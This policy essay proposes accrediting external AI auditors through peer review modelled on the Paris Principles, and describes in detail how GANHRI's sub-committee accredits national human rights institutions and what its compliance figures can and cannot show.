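# Accrediting AI auditors by peer review on the model of the Paris Principles

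## What accreditation is and why AI auditors may need it

Accreditation is a formal decision that a body is fit to carry out a certain kind of assessment. Medical laboratories, engineering schools and firms that test electrical goods commonly have it. This is not true of most AI auditors, the outside bodies that examine an AI company's systems or safety practices and report a judgement.

AI companies are now hiring auditors quickly. SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic have agreed with the White House to engage an external auditor by 31 December 2026 (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, already has access to the company much as an employee would. SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture also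 work as Anthropic's evaluators, the usual word for auditors who mainly test models. OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR, on 16 November, but the commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive had promised.

Neither the criteria nor the institutions for accrediting AI evaluators exist yet, according to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026). In the meantime, each company applies its own criteria. Anthropic looks for expertise, including a grasp of how a test can mislead, and for independence, which rules out evaluators who hold equity in the company. These requirements are sensible, but Anthropic is the company being evaluated, and it both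 wrote them and decides who meets them. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who audits the AI auditors. The question is fair, although Desai runs a firm that sells accredited AI assessments and so has a commercial interest in the answer.

### Company, auditor, accreditor

A manufacturer that wants to sell an electric kettle as safe can have a testing laboratory certify that it meets the safety standard. The laboratory boils the kettle dry, pulls on the cord, and measures the current that leaks through the casing. An accreditor visits the laboratory to check that the meters are calibrated, the staff know the tests, and the kettle maker does not own the laboratory, but it never examines the kettle itself. Shoppers rely on both sets of checks, though they have probably never heard of the accreditor.

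In AI, Anthropic and OpenAI have the role of the kettle maker, and METR and Accenture have the role of the laboratory. Almost no one has the role of the accreditor.

An accreditor of AI auditors would vouch for the auditors, not for the safety of any model. An accredited auditor could still get a particular audit wrong, and an unaccredited one might do excellent work. Kalkar and colleagues argue that the accreditor should carry out no evaluations itself, since it would then be competing with the organisations it judges. They would also have it approve auditors only for defined kinds of work. An organisation that is fit to assess AI tutors in classrooms may not be able to assess a model's ability to break into computer networks.

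### What an AI audit consists of

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest account of AI auditing, focusing on companies at or near the front of the field. It defines an audit as a process in which an outside party with deep access to non-public information verifies a company's claims about safety and security, and evaluates its systems and practices against relevant standards.

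In practice, an AI auditor does three kinds of work. First, it tests models. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), for example, Accenture's specialists will deliberately attack Anthropic's models to find faults (red-teaming), assess whether the models behave as their developers intend, and try to get around their safeguards. Second, the auditor reads governance records and interviews staff to review how the company is run, including how it guards its models against theft, how it uses unreleased systems internally, and who decides that a model is ready and on what evidence. Third, the auditor checks particular claims, such as a stated figure for the computing power used in training or a promise that a certain safeguard is in place.

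Brundage and colleagues want audits to cover four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended system behaviour, information security failures, and harms that come from interacting with AI, such as emotional dependence. They insist that audits examine the whole organisation, because a dangerous model can do harm even if it is never sold.

Audits vary widely in how much they establish. The same paper proposes four "AI Assurance Levels". At the lowest level, the auditor relies heavily on what the company chooses to supply. At the highest, the auditor can rule out that the company is deceiving everyone about something material. The two upper levels are not yet feasible, and the paper places the best work of 2025 at the lowest. Most evaluators that year had no more access than an ordinary customer.

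A correct audit finding may also become misleading within days or weeks, because companies constantly change their models and the software around them. Kalkar and colleagues, who are stricter than most on this point, argue that a finding should apply to one version of a system in one defined use and lapse when either changes. They also object to the focus on leading developers and catastrophic risks, since the same model may draft emails in one office and screen job applicants in another, and only the screening may need an outside audit. This dispute matters for accreditation because an accreditor has to know what kind of work it is accrediting people to do.

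### Why a lenient audit is hard to spot

A clean report can mean either that the auditor looked hard and found nothing or that the auditor did not look hard. Outsiders have trouble telling which, and often find out only after an accident.

A sceptical shopper can buy another kettle and send it to a second laboratory, but nobody can do that with an unreleased model or a company's internal security records. Some of this secrecy is legitimate, because it would be dangerous to publish details of how a model might help someone build a weapon or how a company protects its model files. But Brundage and colleagues also describe less necessary secrecy. Evaluators work under contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and the company can influence what they examine, when they examine it, and what they may publish. Companies' reports often leave out the evaluation methods and sometimes the evaluator's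 name. A hospital deciding whether to buy the system cannot tell from such a report whether the evaluator spent two months inside the company or a week with the public version.

Companies currently choose their evaluators and pay many of them, which gives an evaluator who hopes for repeat business a reason to be lenient. Kalkar and colleagues compare this to the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. A bank that did not get the top rating for its securities from one agency could go to another, and investors who trusted the rating learned too late that it was unreliable. The comparison shows the incentive at work in finance but does not show that any AI evaluator has yielded to it. Still, Anthropic accepts the general point. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that the company is paying Accenture while saying that pooled or government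 funding would be better.

Financial ties are also the easiest to see. Kalkar and colleagues note that the pool of qualified evaluators is small, and that many of them share friends, former employers and ways of thinking with the staff of the companies they assess. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that critics have attacked some evaluators for closeness to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement in which concern about AI catastrophe is common. An accreditor would have to decide which of these ties disqualify an auditor. It is simple to write a rule that keeps people off an audit if they or their close family own equity in the company. Kalkar and colleagues offer no comparable rule for political or ideological commitments and leave the question to further research.

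Even a strict auditor with no stake in the result may miss things, because the methods are new. Krywko observes in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them. A weak audit may therefore reflect leniency, incompetence, or a test that nobody yet knows how to do properly, and the buyer, who sees only the conclusion, cannot tell which.

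### Four ways to control auditors

Other fields have had this problem for a long time, and have controlled their auditors in four main ways:

- Peer review: bodies that do the same work assess one another, as national human rights institutions do.
- Inspection: a regulator that is not itself an auditor re-examines the auditor's actual work files, as the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board does with firms that audit American public companies.
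- Government designation: a state agency decides which organisations count as qualified, as California's Government Operations Agency will do for AI evaluators under a law of September 2026.
- Accreditation by a technical body: specialists in accreditation check an auditor against a written standard, such as ISO/IEC 42006, which covers firms that certify how companies manage AI.

Specialist accreditation and peer review are often combined. ABET, the American nonprofit that accredits engineering and computing degrees, is a specialist accreditor that uses expert peers to review programs against published criteria, with a right of appeal. Kalkar and colleagues cite it to show that an accreditor need not be a branch of government.

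What the controller examines matters more than the label. It can review the auditor as an organisation (its staff, funding and rules on conflicts of interest), or it can open the files of finished audits and check whether the evidence supports the conclusions. An auditor that is properly set up may still do careless work, which only the files will show. Kalkar and colleagues want both kinds of review. Brundage and colleagues likewise ask for an accreditation programme and, separately, an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the accounting board, with power to withdraw accreditation. Several of these authors work at organisations that would come under such a scheme, including METR and Apollo Research, another of OpenAI's four assessors, so they know the work but also have a stake in the rules.

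### The Paris Principles

One existing accreditation scheme relies mainly on peer review and has worked worldwide for a generation. It covers national human rights institutions, which states found, and usually fund, to monitor and promote human rights in their own countries, including by criticising the state. In October 1991, representatives of 24 of these institutions met in Paris at a workshop that the United Nations organised with the French national commission, and adopted a set of principles for how they should be set up and run. The UN General Assembly annexed the text, with very few changes, to its resolution 48/134 of 20 December 1993. Under these Paris Principles, set out in the General Assembly's *National institutions for the promotion and protection of human rights* (1994), an institution should have a broad mandate set in law, members drawn from many parts of society, and fixed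 terms of office. It should have enough money for its own staff and premises, so that the government cannot control it through the budget. It should be free to take up any question within its remit, obtain the documents it needs, and speak to the public directly. Other national institutions now judge whether it meets these standards, through a committee of four that reports to their worldwide association.

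The Paris Principles are an attractive model for AI because a human rights institution must judge the government that pays it, as an AI auditor must judge the company that pays it. The principles cover access to documents, secure funding and the right to publish, which AI evaluators and companies are now negotiating over. Accreditation depends on how an institution is constituted, not on what it concludes about, for example, its country's prisons. An accreditor of AI auditors could similarly assess whether an auditor was free to reach an unwelcome conclusion without having to settle whether a given model is dangerous. The reviewers are also peers who know the work and its pressures. However, the principles hardly address technical skill, and an independent AI auditor may still not know how to test a model.

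The origin of the Paris Principles also calls for some caution. De Beco and Murray, in *A Commentary on the Paris Principles on National Human Rights Institutions*, attribute part of the principles' legitimacy to the institutions having written them themselves, with little interference from states. But they also cite the explanation that no participant wanted its own institution to fall outside the standard, so the participants drafted the principles quickly and made them broad and flexible. The record of the meeting makes this plausible. According to the UN Commission on Human Rights' *Report of the International Workshop on National Institutions* (1991), the Minister of Justice presided over Brazil's council, and Italy's commission needed the Foreign Ministry's approval to publish its report. Only two national institutions anywhere had their existence guaranteed by a constitution. The participants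 were also not writing a test for accreditation, since the accreditation committee began work only in 1999. AI evaluators who now help write the standards for their own trade are in a similar position, except that they can expect to be assessed against those standards.

This raises the questions of whether a scheme of this kind could accredit AI auditors and how strict its record suggests such a scheme would be. The UN Secretary-General's *Activities of the Global Alliance of National Human Rights Institutions* (2024) reports that 90 of the 118 human rights institutions that hold accreditation, or 76 per cent, are in full compliance, which is higher than the share of roughly two-thirds often cited for human rights institutions. A share of that size might mean that most of these institutions are independent, but it might equally mean that the standard is loose or that peers are reluctant to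 fail one another.

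## How national human rights institutions are accredited

The Global Alliance of National Human Rights Institutions (GANHRI) accredits national human rights institutions. Its four-member Sub-Committee on Accreditation reviews each applicant and recommends A status for full compliance with the Paris Principles or B status for partial compliance. The value of either status depends on what the principles require, how the committee interprets them, and who can correct the committee's mistakes.

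### What the Paris Principles require

The Paris Principles, which run to only a few pages, require a broad legal mandate set out in the constitution or a statute. The ICC Sub-Committee on Accreditation's *General Observations*, which date from when GANHRI was called the International Coordinating Committee, rule out founding an institution by an executive instrument, such as a government decree, because it cannot ensure permanence and independence. The government could close the institution by issuing another decree.

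The principles also list the groups from which an institution may draw its members: human rights organisations, trade unions, professional bodies such as associations of lawyers or journalists, schools of religious and philosophical thought, universities and parliament. Government departments may send people too, but only as advisers.

An official act of appointment must set the length of each member's term. The principles contain no rule on dismissal, so the committee treats it as part of the stable mandate that independence requires. GANHRI's (2017) review of Greece's commission covered the grounds for removing a member, which included incapacity and proven inefficiency, and the secret ballot by which the other members voted on removal.

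The committee takes the requirement of adequate funding to mean that an institution's funding should grow with its responsibilities. For example, Belgium's federal human rights institute had taken on support for whistle-blowers and a national role in countering lawsuits meant to silence critics. The committee recommended in GANHRI's *Report and Recommendations of the Session of the Sub-Committee on Accreditation (SCA)* (2023) that the institute press for the funding it needed.

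An institution must have the power to hear any person and to obtain documents. The power to handle individual complaints is optional.

An institution could satisfy every clause while doing very little, so the committee assesses compliance in practice as well as in law. It learns about the practice only from documents, outside submissions and an interview. The procedure does not include a visit, and nobody re-examines the institution's past investigations to judge their quality.

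### How the General Observations turn clauses into tests

The committee interprets the short clauses in its General Observations, which it drafts and GANHRI's executive, the Bureau, adopts. The Asia Pacific Forum, a regional network, compares them to the general comments in which UN committees interpret human rights treaties, but says they are shorter and do not refer to the accreditation committee's past decisions. To find out how the committee has applied an observation to other institutions, an applicant has to read the committee's session reports or, since 2024, search a GANHRI database of every recommendation since 2017.

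An institution risks being found non-compliant with the principles if it falls substantially short of an observation, or if it has ignored an earlier recommendation and cannot give a reasonable explanation.

Observation 1.8, on the choice of an institution's members, is a good example of how much the committee adds. The underlying clause in the principles requires an appointment procedure, "whether by means of an election or otherwise", that guarantees pluralist representation of the groups listed above. From this clause, GANHRI's *Selection and Appointment of the Decision-Making Body of NHRIs* (2018) derives five requirements:

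- advertise vacancies broadly;
- attract as many candidates as possible from a wide range of social groups;
- consult widely, or let others take part, from application through to appointment;
- judge applicants by objective, published criteria fixed in advance;
- choose members to serve as individuals and not on behalf of their organisations.

The committee also recommends that states put the procedure into law or binding rules.

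Some of this goes well beyond the clause, which does not mention selection on merit. The clause also refers to "representatives" of unions, universities and the other groups, whereas under the observation, members should represent only themselves. GANHRI's reason is that such members are likely to make the institution more independent and professional. That is plausible, but it is the institutions' own reading of a text that states adopted in 1993.

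South Korea's commission had to meet this test between 2014 and 2016. The committee first put off re-accrediting it in March 2014. By October the law had not changed, and the commission offered a guideline for selecting members as a stopgap. According to the Sub-Committee on Accreditation's report on its October session, *승인소위원회 보고서(2014. 10.)* (2014), the guideline was not binding and had no clear and uniform criteria or mechanism for broad consultation. Three authorities nominate the Korean members, and each was to write its own rules, so the country might have ended up with three procedures.

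The committee deferred the case twice more. It then recommended A status in GANHRI's *Report of the Sub-Committee on Accreditation* (2016) and commended the commission for securing a change in the law that set eligibility criteria and allowed civil society organisations to recommend candidates. This was a fair result for two years of deferrals, since the committee had no power over the Korean legislature.

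The observations can be stricter than the principles. Belgium's law repeats almost word for word the Paris clause on hearing people and obtaining documents, but GANHRI still faulted it for not giving the institute the right to enter prisons and other public premises unannounced.

They do not settle how serious a fault must be to rule out A status. At the same session in March 2023, the committee found fault with the mandates of both the Belgian institute and the Canadian Human Rights Commission. Belgian law confines the institute to federal matters that no other specialised body covers. The Canadian commission's power to investigate mainly concerns discrimination in the provision of services. Both institutions told the committee that in practice they worked on a wide range of rights. Canada kept its A status, while Belgium received a B, mainly because of the narrow mandate and the missing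 right of entry. The Belgian restriction looks more serious, since it excludes whole levels of government, and both grades may well be right, but the line between them is a matter of judgement. The Asia Pacific Forum records that the committee also objected in 2019 to Ghana reserving its commission's top posts for lawyers, and Ghana's commission still has A status.

### Who sits on the committee

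Each of the four regional networks (Africa, the Americas, Asia and the Pacific, and Europe) appoints one A-status institution for a renewable three-year term. The members choose one of themselves as chair for a one-year term, renewable twice. In mid-2024 the members were the institutions of Croatia, Honduras, New Zealand and South Africa. The UN human rights office acts as secretariat and attends as a permanent observer. GANHRI's head office and the regional networks also send observers.

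The UN Secretary-General counted only 25 institutions that had served on the committee between 1999 and early 2024. He attributed the low number to cost, because members pay for their own travel, and to language, because the committee works in English. Reviewers therefore tend to come from institutions that can afford the travel and can work in English.

The committee meets twice a year. In 2023 it added an online segment to each session, which raised the average meeting time from 50 hours a session to 65. But its average caseload had also grown, from 15 institutions a session to 19, so each case gets a little under three and a half hours, about the same as before.

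An institution under review can object to a reviewer over a real or perceived conflict of interest. GANHRI's *Before the session* gives the deadlines. At least 30 days before the session, the members name the people who will attend, and the secretariat publishes the names at least 28 days before. The institution has until 21 days before the session to object, and the Bureau must rule on the objection at least seven days before.

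Members also come up for review. When South Africa's turn came in the first session of 2024, Kenya took its seat on the committee. Great Britain's Equality and Human Rights Commission, which sat on the committee in early 2023, underwent a special review between then and mid-2024. These rules address conflicts in particular cases, but not the more general problem that every reviewer will later face a committee of its peers, which may include an institution it once judged.

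### The review, from application to interview

An A-status institution must apply for re-accreditation every five years. It submits a statement of compliance explaining how it meets each principle. According to the Asia Pacific Forum's *Guide to the international accreditation process*, it should attach its founding law, an outline of its structure with staffing and budget, its latest annual report, and any other relevant documents.

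Civil society organisations and individuals can also make submissions. The secretariat forwards these to the institution, which may reply in writing or at the interview. It also forwards media reports and other published material that raises concerns and that the institution may not have seen. It does not usually forward the public findings of UN human rights bodies, because an institution ought to know what the UN has published about it. The committee may still ask about those findings.

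Without a visit, these outside submissions are the main check on what an institution says about itself. The UN Secretary-General counted 97 submissions between October 2022 and June 2024, about a third more than in the previous period. They concerned only 27 of the more than 50 institutions the committee considered in that time, so about half had no outside submissions.

The secretariat next summarizes all the relevant information, including what UN and other international bodies have found. The institution has one week to correct factual errors in the summary. The committee then receives the summary and the institution's unedited reply. The UN office has no vote, but it has a good deal of influence because its staff decide what goes into the summary that the four busy institutions on the committee work from.

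At the session, the staff member who wrote the summary presents the case and points out possible concerns. The observers from the regional network and GANHRI's head office add what they know about the institution and its country, and the members draw up their questions.

The interview used to take place by telephone or video link. It is now in person only, according to GANHRI's *During the session*, and the institution may speak Arabic, English, French or Spanish. If the committee plans to rely on damaging information that the institution has not yet had a chance to answer, it must raise that information in the interview. The committee also routinely asks which recommendations would help the institution. An institution whose government underfunds it can use this question to get its complaint into an official report.

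The members then deliberate and try to reach a consensus. If they cannot, three votes out of four are enough to decide. In the rare case of a tie that more discussion is unlikely to break, the chair has the deciding vote.

On the last day they go through the draft report on all the institutions together, which helps them treat similar cases consistently. For each concern, the report describes the problem, the relevant requirement, and what the institution should do. GANHRI's *After the session* notes that observers as well as members take part in the drafting. This is hard to reconcile with the Secretary-General's 2024 request that observers from GANHRI and its networks neither argue for a particular grade nor join in the decision.

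### Who can challenge a recommendation

The committee makes a recommendation to the Bureau, which has the final decision but in most cases does not need to act. The Bureau has 16 members, four from each region, all with A status. Once an institution receives the recommendation, it has 28 days to challenge it by letter to GANHRI's chairperson. If it sends no letter, the recommendation stands, and a Bureau member who disagrees cannot reopen the matter.

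If the institution challenges, at least one Bureau member must support the challenge within 20 days. The other members then have another 20 days to add their support. The challenge reaches a Bureau meeting only if at least four members from at least two regions support it. Each region has four seats, so even if all four members from the institution's own region support the challenge, it still needs a supporter from another region.

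GANHRI's *SCA Procedure for Challenge Before the Bureau* (2017) limits the Bureau at that meeting to the issues in the challenge letter and the evidence that the committee had. The Bureau decides whether the committee has sufficiently shown that the institution falls substantially short of the principles, as interpreted in the General Observations. The challenge succeeds if, for example, the committee relied on something outside the principles or reached an arbitrary conclusion. The Bureau then sends the case back for the committee to reconsider at its next session, rather than awarding a grade itself.

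These rules give an institution some protection against a harsh decision but offer no remedy for a lenient one, because only the applicant can challenge a decision and no applicant will challenge an A. A civil society group that thinks the committee disregarded its evidence cannot appeal, though it can resubmit the evidence and ask for a special review.

Once the recommendations are final, the UN human rights office publishes the report, so anyone can read the committee's reasons, including its reasons for giving an A to an institution they think it should have refused.

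### What the committee can decide

Officially, A status means full compliance with the Paris Principles, but GANHRI acknowledges that no institution complies fully. In practice, it means the committee found no fault serious enough to prevent the institution from acting effectively and independently. Every A therefore comes with recommendations for improvement.

B status usually reflects several faults in an institution's structure, effectiveness or independence. The committee "notes with concern" the faults that are the main reasons for the B status, and "notes" the others. GANHRI stresses that a B-status institution may still be effective. An applicant can also receive no status, as the Dominican Republic's institution did when the committee found that it did not meet the minimum requirements.

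The committee may also defer a case. GANHRI's *SCA Practice Note 1* (2017) allows this when the committee has serious concerns that the institution could still address, when the institution has left earlier recommendations unanswered, when a relevant law is about to change, or when the country is too unstable for a proper review. A deferral usually lasts a year and should exceed two only in exceptional circumstances. Some have lasted much longer. The committee first deferred Argentina's re-accreditation in November 2016 and did not complete it until October 2023. An institution cannot challenge a deferral, but it has little reason to, because it keeps its existing status in the meantime.

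If the committee wants to lower a grade, it must give the institution notice and a year to produce written evidence that it still complies. The institution keeps its status during that year. The committee recommended downgrading Nepal's commission in October 2022 but confirmed its A status a year later. Sri Lanka's commission received its warning in October 2021, dropped to B in October 2022, and regained its A in the first half of 2024.

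The committee can open a special review at any time, so it need not wait five years to act if a government packs an institution with loyalists just after a regular review. GANHRI's *SCA Practice Note 2* (2017) gives four typical grounds: a significant change to the institution's founding law, a political change that hampers its work, conduct that casts doubt on its independence, and credible information from outsiders that its circumstances have changed. Failure to respond properly to serious human rights violations counts as conduct that casts doubt on independence, so in a special review the committee does look at what the institution has done. The committee must also bear in mind that an effective institution will make enemies, some of whom will complain about it. The institution receives the reasons for the review and can respond to them, but it cannot challenge the decision to open one.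 The committee has 18 months to finish the review.

Suspension is the fastest measure and does not require a year's wait. In July 2023 the military leaders who had just taken power in Niger dissolved the country's constitutional bodies, which led to the suspension of its human rights commission. The committee had recommended the commission for A status not long before.

### The reviews of Russia and Myanmar

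Until 2023, special reviews and suspension applied only to A-status institutions. On 15 March of that year, GANHRI's members amended its Statute to extend both measures to B-status institutions and to allow the committee to recommend removing an institution's accreditation (GANHRI, 2023).

The committee met in Geneva the following week and decided, under the new rules, to open special reviews of Myanmar's commission, which had B status, and of Russia's Commissioner for Human Rights. By then Myanmar had been under military rule for two years, and Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine had lasted a year.

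The committee considered both cases that autumn and recommended that both institutions lose their accreditation. Myanmar's commission challenged the recommendation. According to GANHRI's *Report and Recommendations of the Session of the Sub-Committee on Accreditation (SCA)* (2023) for September and October, the commission was the only institution from that session whose case was still open on 29 November. The recommendation still stood the following July. But GANHRI noted that, under the one-year rule, the commission kept its B status until the second session of 2024 so that it could try to show that it still partly complied.

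The committee suspended Russia's institution while its removal was pending. In July 2024, sixteen months after the two reviews opened, the UN Secretary-General reported that the Russian institution was under suspension and that Myanmar's still held B status. The final decision on both was due at the committee's second session that year.

The committee can evidently act between cycles, and against institutions in states that are unlikely to welcome this. It took about seven months to reach a view on each institution. The delay came afterwards, from the year of grace. That year suits an institution with a bad law that parliament might amend. It suits Myanmar's commission less well, because a commission under military rule could hardly have restored its independence in a year, and meanwhile it could keep presenting itself as internationally accredited.

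### What A status buys and who pays for the reviews

An institution with A status can speak under any agenda item at the UN Human Rights Council, which has 47 member states. It can speak directly after its country's government when the Council adopts the results of its periodic review of the country, or when one of the UN's independent experts presents a report on a visit there. This right is valuable to an institution whose government would prefer to be the only one speaking for the country. A-status institutions can also nominate candidates for the independent expert posts.

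A-status institutions can vote in GANHRI, hold office and sit on the accreditation committee. According to the Asia Pacific Forum's *GANHRI Statute*, B-status institutions may attend GANHRI's meetings but cannot vote or hold governance positions. So only institutions that already have A status set and apply the accreditation rules.

Few institutions use their right to speak at any one session of the Human Rights Council. At the session in early 2024, 12 institutions made 43 statements. GANHRI's *61st session of the Human Rights Council* (2026) lists 43 contributions from institutions in 20 countries. For other institutions, the grade may matter more at home, where a government can cite it as evidence of good faith. Governments also have a reason to care about the grade because the UN's Sustainable Development Goals include an indicator for whether a country has an institution that complies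 with the Paris Principles.

The reviewers and the UN bear most of the cost of the reviews. The member institutions that act as reviewers pay for their own travel and contribute their staff's time. The UN human rights office provides the secretariat, the meeting rooms, the video links and the translation of the final reports. For years it did this within its existing budget while the caseload grew. In 2023 the summaries that institutions had to check within a week were available only in English, which the committee attributed to a lack of money.

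In GANHRI's *NHRIs share experiences and insights on accreditation process* (2025), Vladlen Stefanov, who heads the UN section that acts as secretariat, said that Human Rights Council resolution 57/23, of 2024, was the first in which states called for resources to support the committee's sessions. Australia, which sponsored the resolution with Timor-Leste, said it had secured money for translation and interpretation. This funding now allows institutions to answer questions in Arabic, French or Spanish.

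Better language services may also allow more institutions to serve as reviewers, although members' travel costs remain an obstacle. Continued UN support will depend on the UN's finances, and in 2026 GANHRI described a serious liquidity crisis at the Human Rights Council that had already cut its meeting time.

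## What the compliance figures show

About two-thirds of national human rights institutions have A status if the count includes bodies that failed accreditation, and about three-quarters do if it excludes them. Fewer than half the world's countries have an A-status institution. All three figures come from the same grades, and none measures how often the accreditation committee grades correctly.

### Where "roughly two-thirds" comes from

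GANHRI's *Chart of the Status of National Institutions* (2019) listed 79 institutions with A status in May 2019, or 64 per cent of the total. Another 35 had B status and 10 had C, a grade for non-compliance that GANHRI no longer gives. The January 2021 edition listed 84 institutions with A status out of 127, or 66 per cent. SDG16 Now's *Target 16.a*, a review of progress on one of the UN's development targets, gives 89 out of 130 for November 2022, or 68 per cent. All three shares are close to the commonly cited two-thirds.

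Two years later the share was 77 per cent, with 91 of the 118 institutions in GANHRI's *Chart of the Status of National Institutions* (2024) holding an A. Only two more institutions held an A than before, and most of the increase in the share came from GANHRI dropping the ten C bodies from the count.

| Date | A | B | C | As among all graded bodies | As among A and B only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
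| May 2019 | 79 | 35 | 10 | 64% | 69% |
| January 2021 | 84 | 33 | 10 | 66% | 72% |
| November 2022 | 89 | 31 | 10 | 68% | 74% |
| November 2024 | 91 | 27 | not counted | not available | 77% |

If C bodies are excluded in both years, the share of compliant institutions rises by three points between 2022 and 2024 instead of nine. Nearly all of that rise comes from the fall in the number of B-status institutions. Some, such as Sri Lanka's, moved up, but others left the list. Myanmar's commission and Russia's commissioner both lost their accreditation at the committee's second session of 2024. Removing Myanmar's commission slightly raised the share of compliant institutions because it left one fewer B-status institution in the denominator.

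There were good reasons to drop the ten bodies graded C, since most of them are irrelevant to how today's institutions are doing. They included Hong Kong's Equal Opportunities Commission, Puerto Rico's ombudsman and two Swiss commissions, one on women's issues and one on racism. GANHRI had graded none of the ten since 2011. Madagascar appeared twice in the 2021 chart, with a C for its old commission and an A for its new one.

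The chart no longer includes refusals, however, so readers can't use it to judge how strict the committee is. The 2024 chart omits the Dominican Republic's institution, for example, which the committee turned down. If an accreditor of AI auditors published only the names of the auditors it had approved, readers likewise couldn't tell whether a list of 20 came from 21 applicants or 60.

### Counting countries instead of institutions

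The UN's development indicator counts countries, of which 89 had an A-status institution in 2025 and another 26 had one with B status (UN Statistics Division, *The Sustainable Development Goals Extended Report 2026*, 2026). The 89 are 77 per cent of the 115 countries with an accredited institution, but only 46 per cent of UN members and observers.

The other 80 countries have no accredited institution. In November 2024 they included the United States, China, Japan, Brazil and Italy. Some of these countries have human rights bodies, but the committee has not accredited them.

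Counts of countries are also lower than counts of institutions because some countries have more than one institution. The United Kingdom has three A-status institutions, for Great Britain, Northern Ireland and Scotland. Belgium has two B-status institutions. Bulgaria has an A-status ombudsman and a B-status anti-discrimination commission. In November 2024, the 118 institutions therefore belonged to 114 countries. Our World in Data's *Countries with accredited independent national human rights institutions* (2025) gives each country a single code (2 for A status, 1 for B and 0 for none), so a country like Bulgaria cannot appear under both grades.

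The UN also reports that the 89 countries contain 55 per cent of the world's population. India alone has more than a sixth of the world's people, so if its commission lost its A status, the share covered would drop to well under half, even though the number of countries would fall only to 88.

### Growth since 2015 and the stall in 2025

In 2015, 70 countries had an A-status institution, and over the following decade the number rose by about two a year on average. The UN Secretary-General calculated in mid-2024 that meeting the UN's goal of one in every country by 2030 would require about 18 more a year.

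The number of countries with an A-status institution did not grow in 2025. It rose slightly in Latin America and the Caribbean and fell in Western Asia and North Africa. Sub-Saharan Africa has made the largest gains since 2015, and more than half its countries now have an A-status institution. The share is nearly six in ten in Europe and North America but only about 11 per cent among small island states, perhaps because small states find it hard to staff and pay for a separate institution.

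The flat total may reflect a halt in progress, as the UN Statistics Division presents it, or it may reflect the committee doing its job by withdrawing A status from several institutions that had lost their independence. The count alone does not distinguish between these explanations.

The UN human rights office acts as the committee's secretariat and is also responsible for the indicator, which improves whenever another country gets an A. The figures contain no evidence that its staff favour applicants, but it would still be better to separate the two jobs. A government that had promised a certain number of accredited AI auditors by a certain date would have a similar reason to welcome a lenient accreditor.

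### Why a pass share cannot show accuracy

Suppose that 100 institutions apply for accreditation, that 60 of them are truly independent, and that the committee passes 90 per cent of the independent institutions and 35 per cent of the others. It then passes 54 independent institutions and 14 others. That makes 68 in all, the same percentage as in the real count of November 2022. But 14 of those 68, or about one in five, should not have passed, and 6 independent institutions have failed.

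Now suppose that 68 of the 100 are independent and that a perfect committee passes exactly those. The pass share is again 68 per cent. A committee that ignored the evidence and passed 68 at random would report the same figure.

The general relationship is:

pass share = (b × s) + ((1 − b) × f)

Here b is the share of applicants that are truly independent, s is the share of those that the committee passes, and f is the share of the other applicants that it passes. In the first example this is (0.60 × 0.90) + (0.40 × 0.35) = 0.68. GANHRI's charts give only the total on the left. The three quantities on the right are unknown, and many combinations of them produce the same total, so the committee could be excellent or useless.

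Changes over time are also hard to interpret. A rise from 74 to 77 per cent could mean that institutions had improved, that the committee had become more lenient, or that weak institutions had stopped applying.

The committee renewed the A status of Russia's commissioner in June 2021, less than two years before suspending the institution. The A might have been a mistake, or the institution might have changed after the invasion of Ukraine, but the compliance figures included it as one compliant institution in either case.

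To find out how accurate the grades are, someone would have to re-examine a sample of institutions with more evidence than the committee had, for example by visiting, reading the files of past investigations and interviewing people who had complained. Accounting regulators do something similar when they re-examine finished audits. The sample would have to include failures as well as passes. In the hypothetical case, reviewers would find that 14 of the 68 passes were undeserved and that 6 of the 32 failures deserved to pass. From those two numbers they could work out the 60 independent institutions, the 90 per cent and the 35 per cent.

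This assumes that the second examiners are right and that an institution is either independent or not. But independence is a matter of degree, and two careful examiners might disagree about a borderline case. It would also be useful to know how often examiners disagreed.

### Whether better safeguards go with better work

Researchers have mostly asked whether human rights institutions make a difference, and whether those with stronger legal protections do better work.

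The study closest to the committee's own concerns is Linos and Pegram (2017), *What Works in Human Rights Institutions?*. It uses data from 107 countries on 22 institutional safeguards, including protection from dismissal, the power to compel evidence, and the power to start an investigation without waiting for a complaint. The study combined statistical analysis with case studies. It also included data on each country's level of democracy, wealth, trade and armed conflicts, since any of these might affect how well an institution can work. Linos and Pegram found that formal safeguards contribute greatly to effectiveness, even in authoritarian states and countries in transition. The pattern was similar when they moved the dividing line between democracies and other countries.

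This is encouraging, because the committee spends so much of its time on founding laws and would be grading the wrong thing if legal protections had no effect. But the study concerns the safeguards themselves, not A status, which is the committee's overall judgement of an institution's law and practice. An institution may have many of the 22 safeguards and still hold B status, or lack an important one and hold A status. The German Institute for Human Rights, for example, began with a motion of parliament instead of a law and has held A status since 2003.

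Linos and Pegram also found that the power to handle complaints from individuals is particularly useful because it helps an institution build broad public support. The Paris Principles make this power optional, so an institution can fully comply without it.

The main example is Peru's ombudsman. The Universal Rights Group's *Twenty-five years later, how much do national human rights institutions matter?* reports that the office received 16,478 cases in 1997 and 130,616 in 2016, and attributes the growth to the office's success in handling complaints and using them to identify wider abuses. It adds that the general finding is not straightforward. A growing caseload is an ambiguous measure of success, since people may complain more because they trust the ombudsman, because they have heard of it, or because officials are treating them worse.

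An earlier working paper, Linos and Pegram (2015), asked 60 experts, including heads of human rights institutions, which safeguards matter most, and 36 replied. On a scale where 5 meant very important, the power to investigate on the institution's own initiative scored 5.0, with almost no disagreement. A basis in the constitution or a statute scored 4.8, and a broad mandate and protection from dismissal without cause each scored 4.7. Representation of civil society scored 3.9, with much more disagreement, and enforcement powers scored only 3.1.

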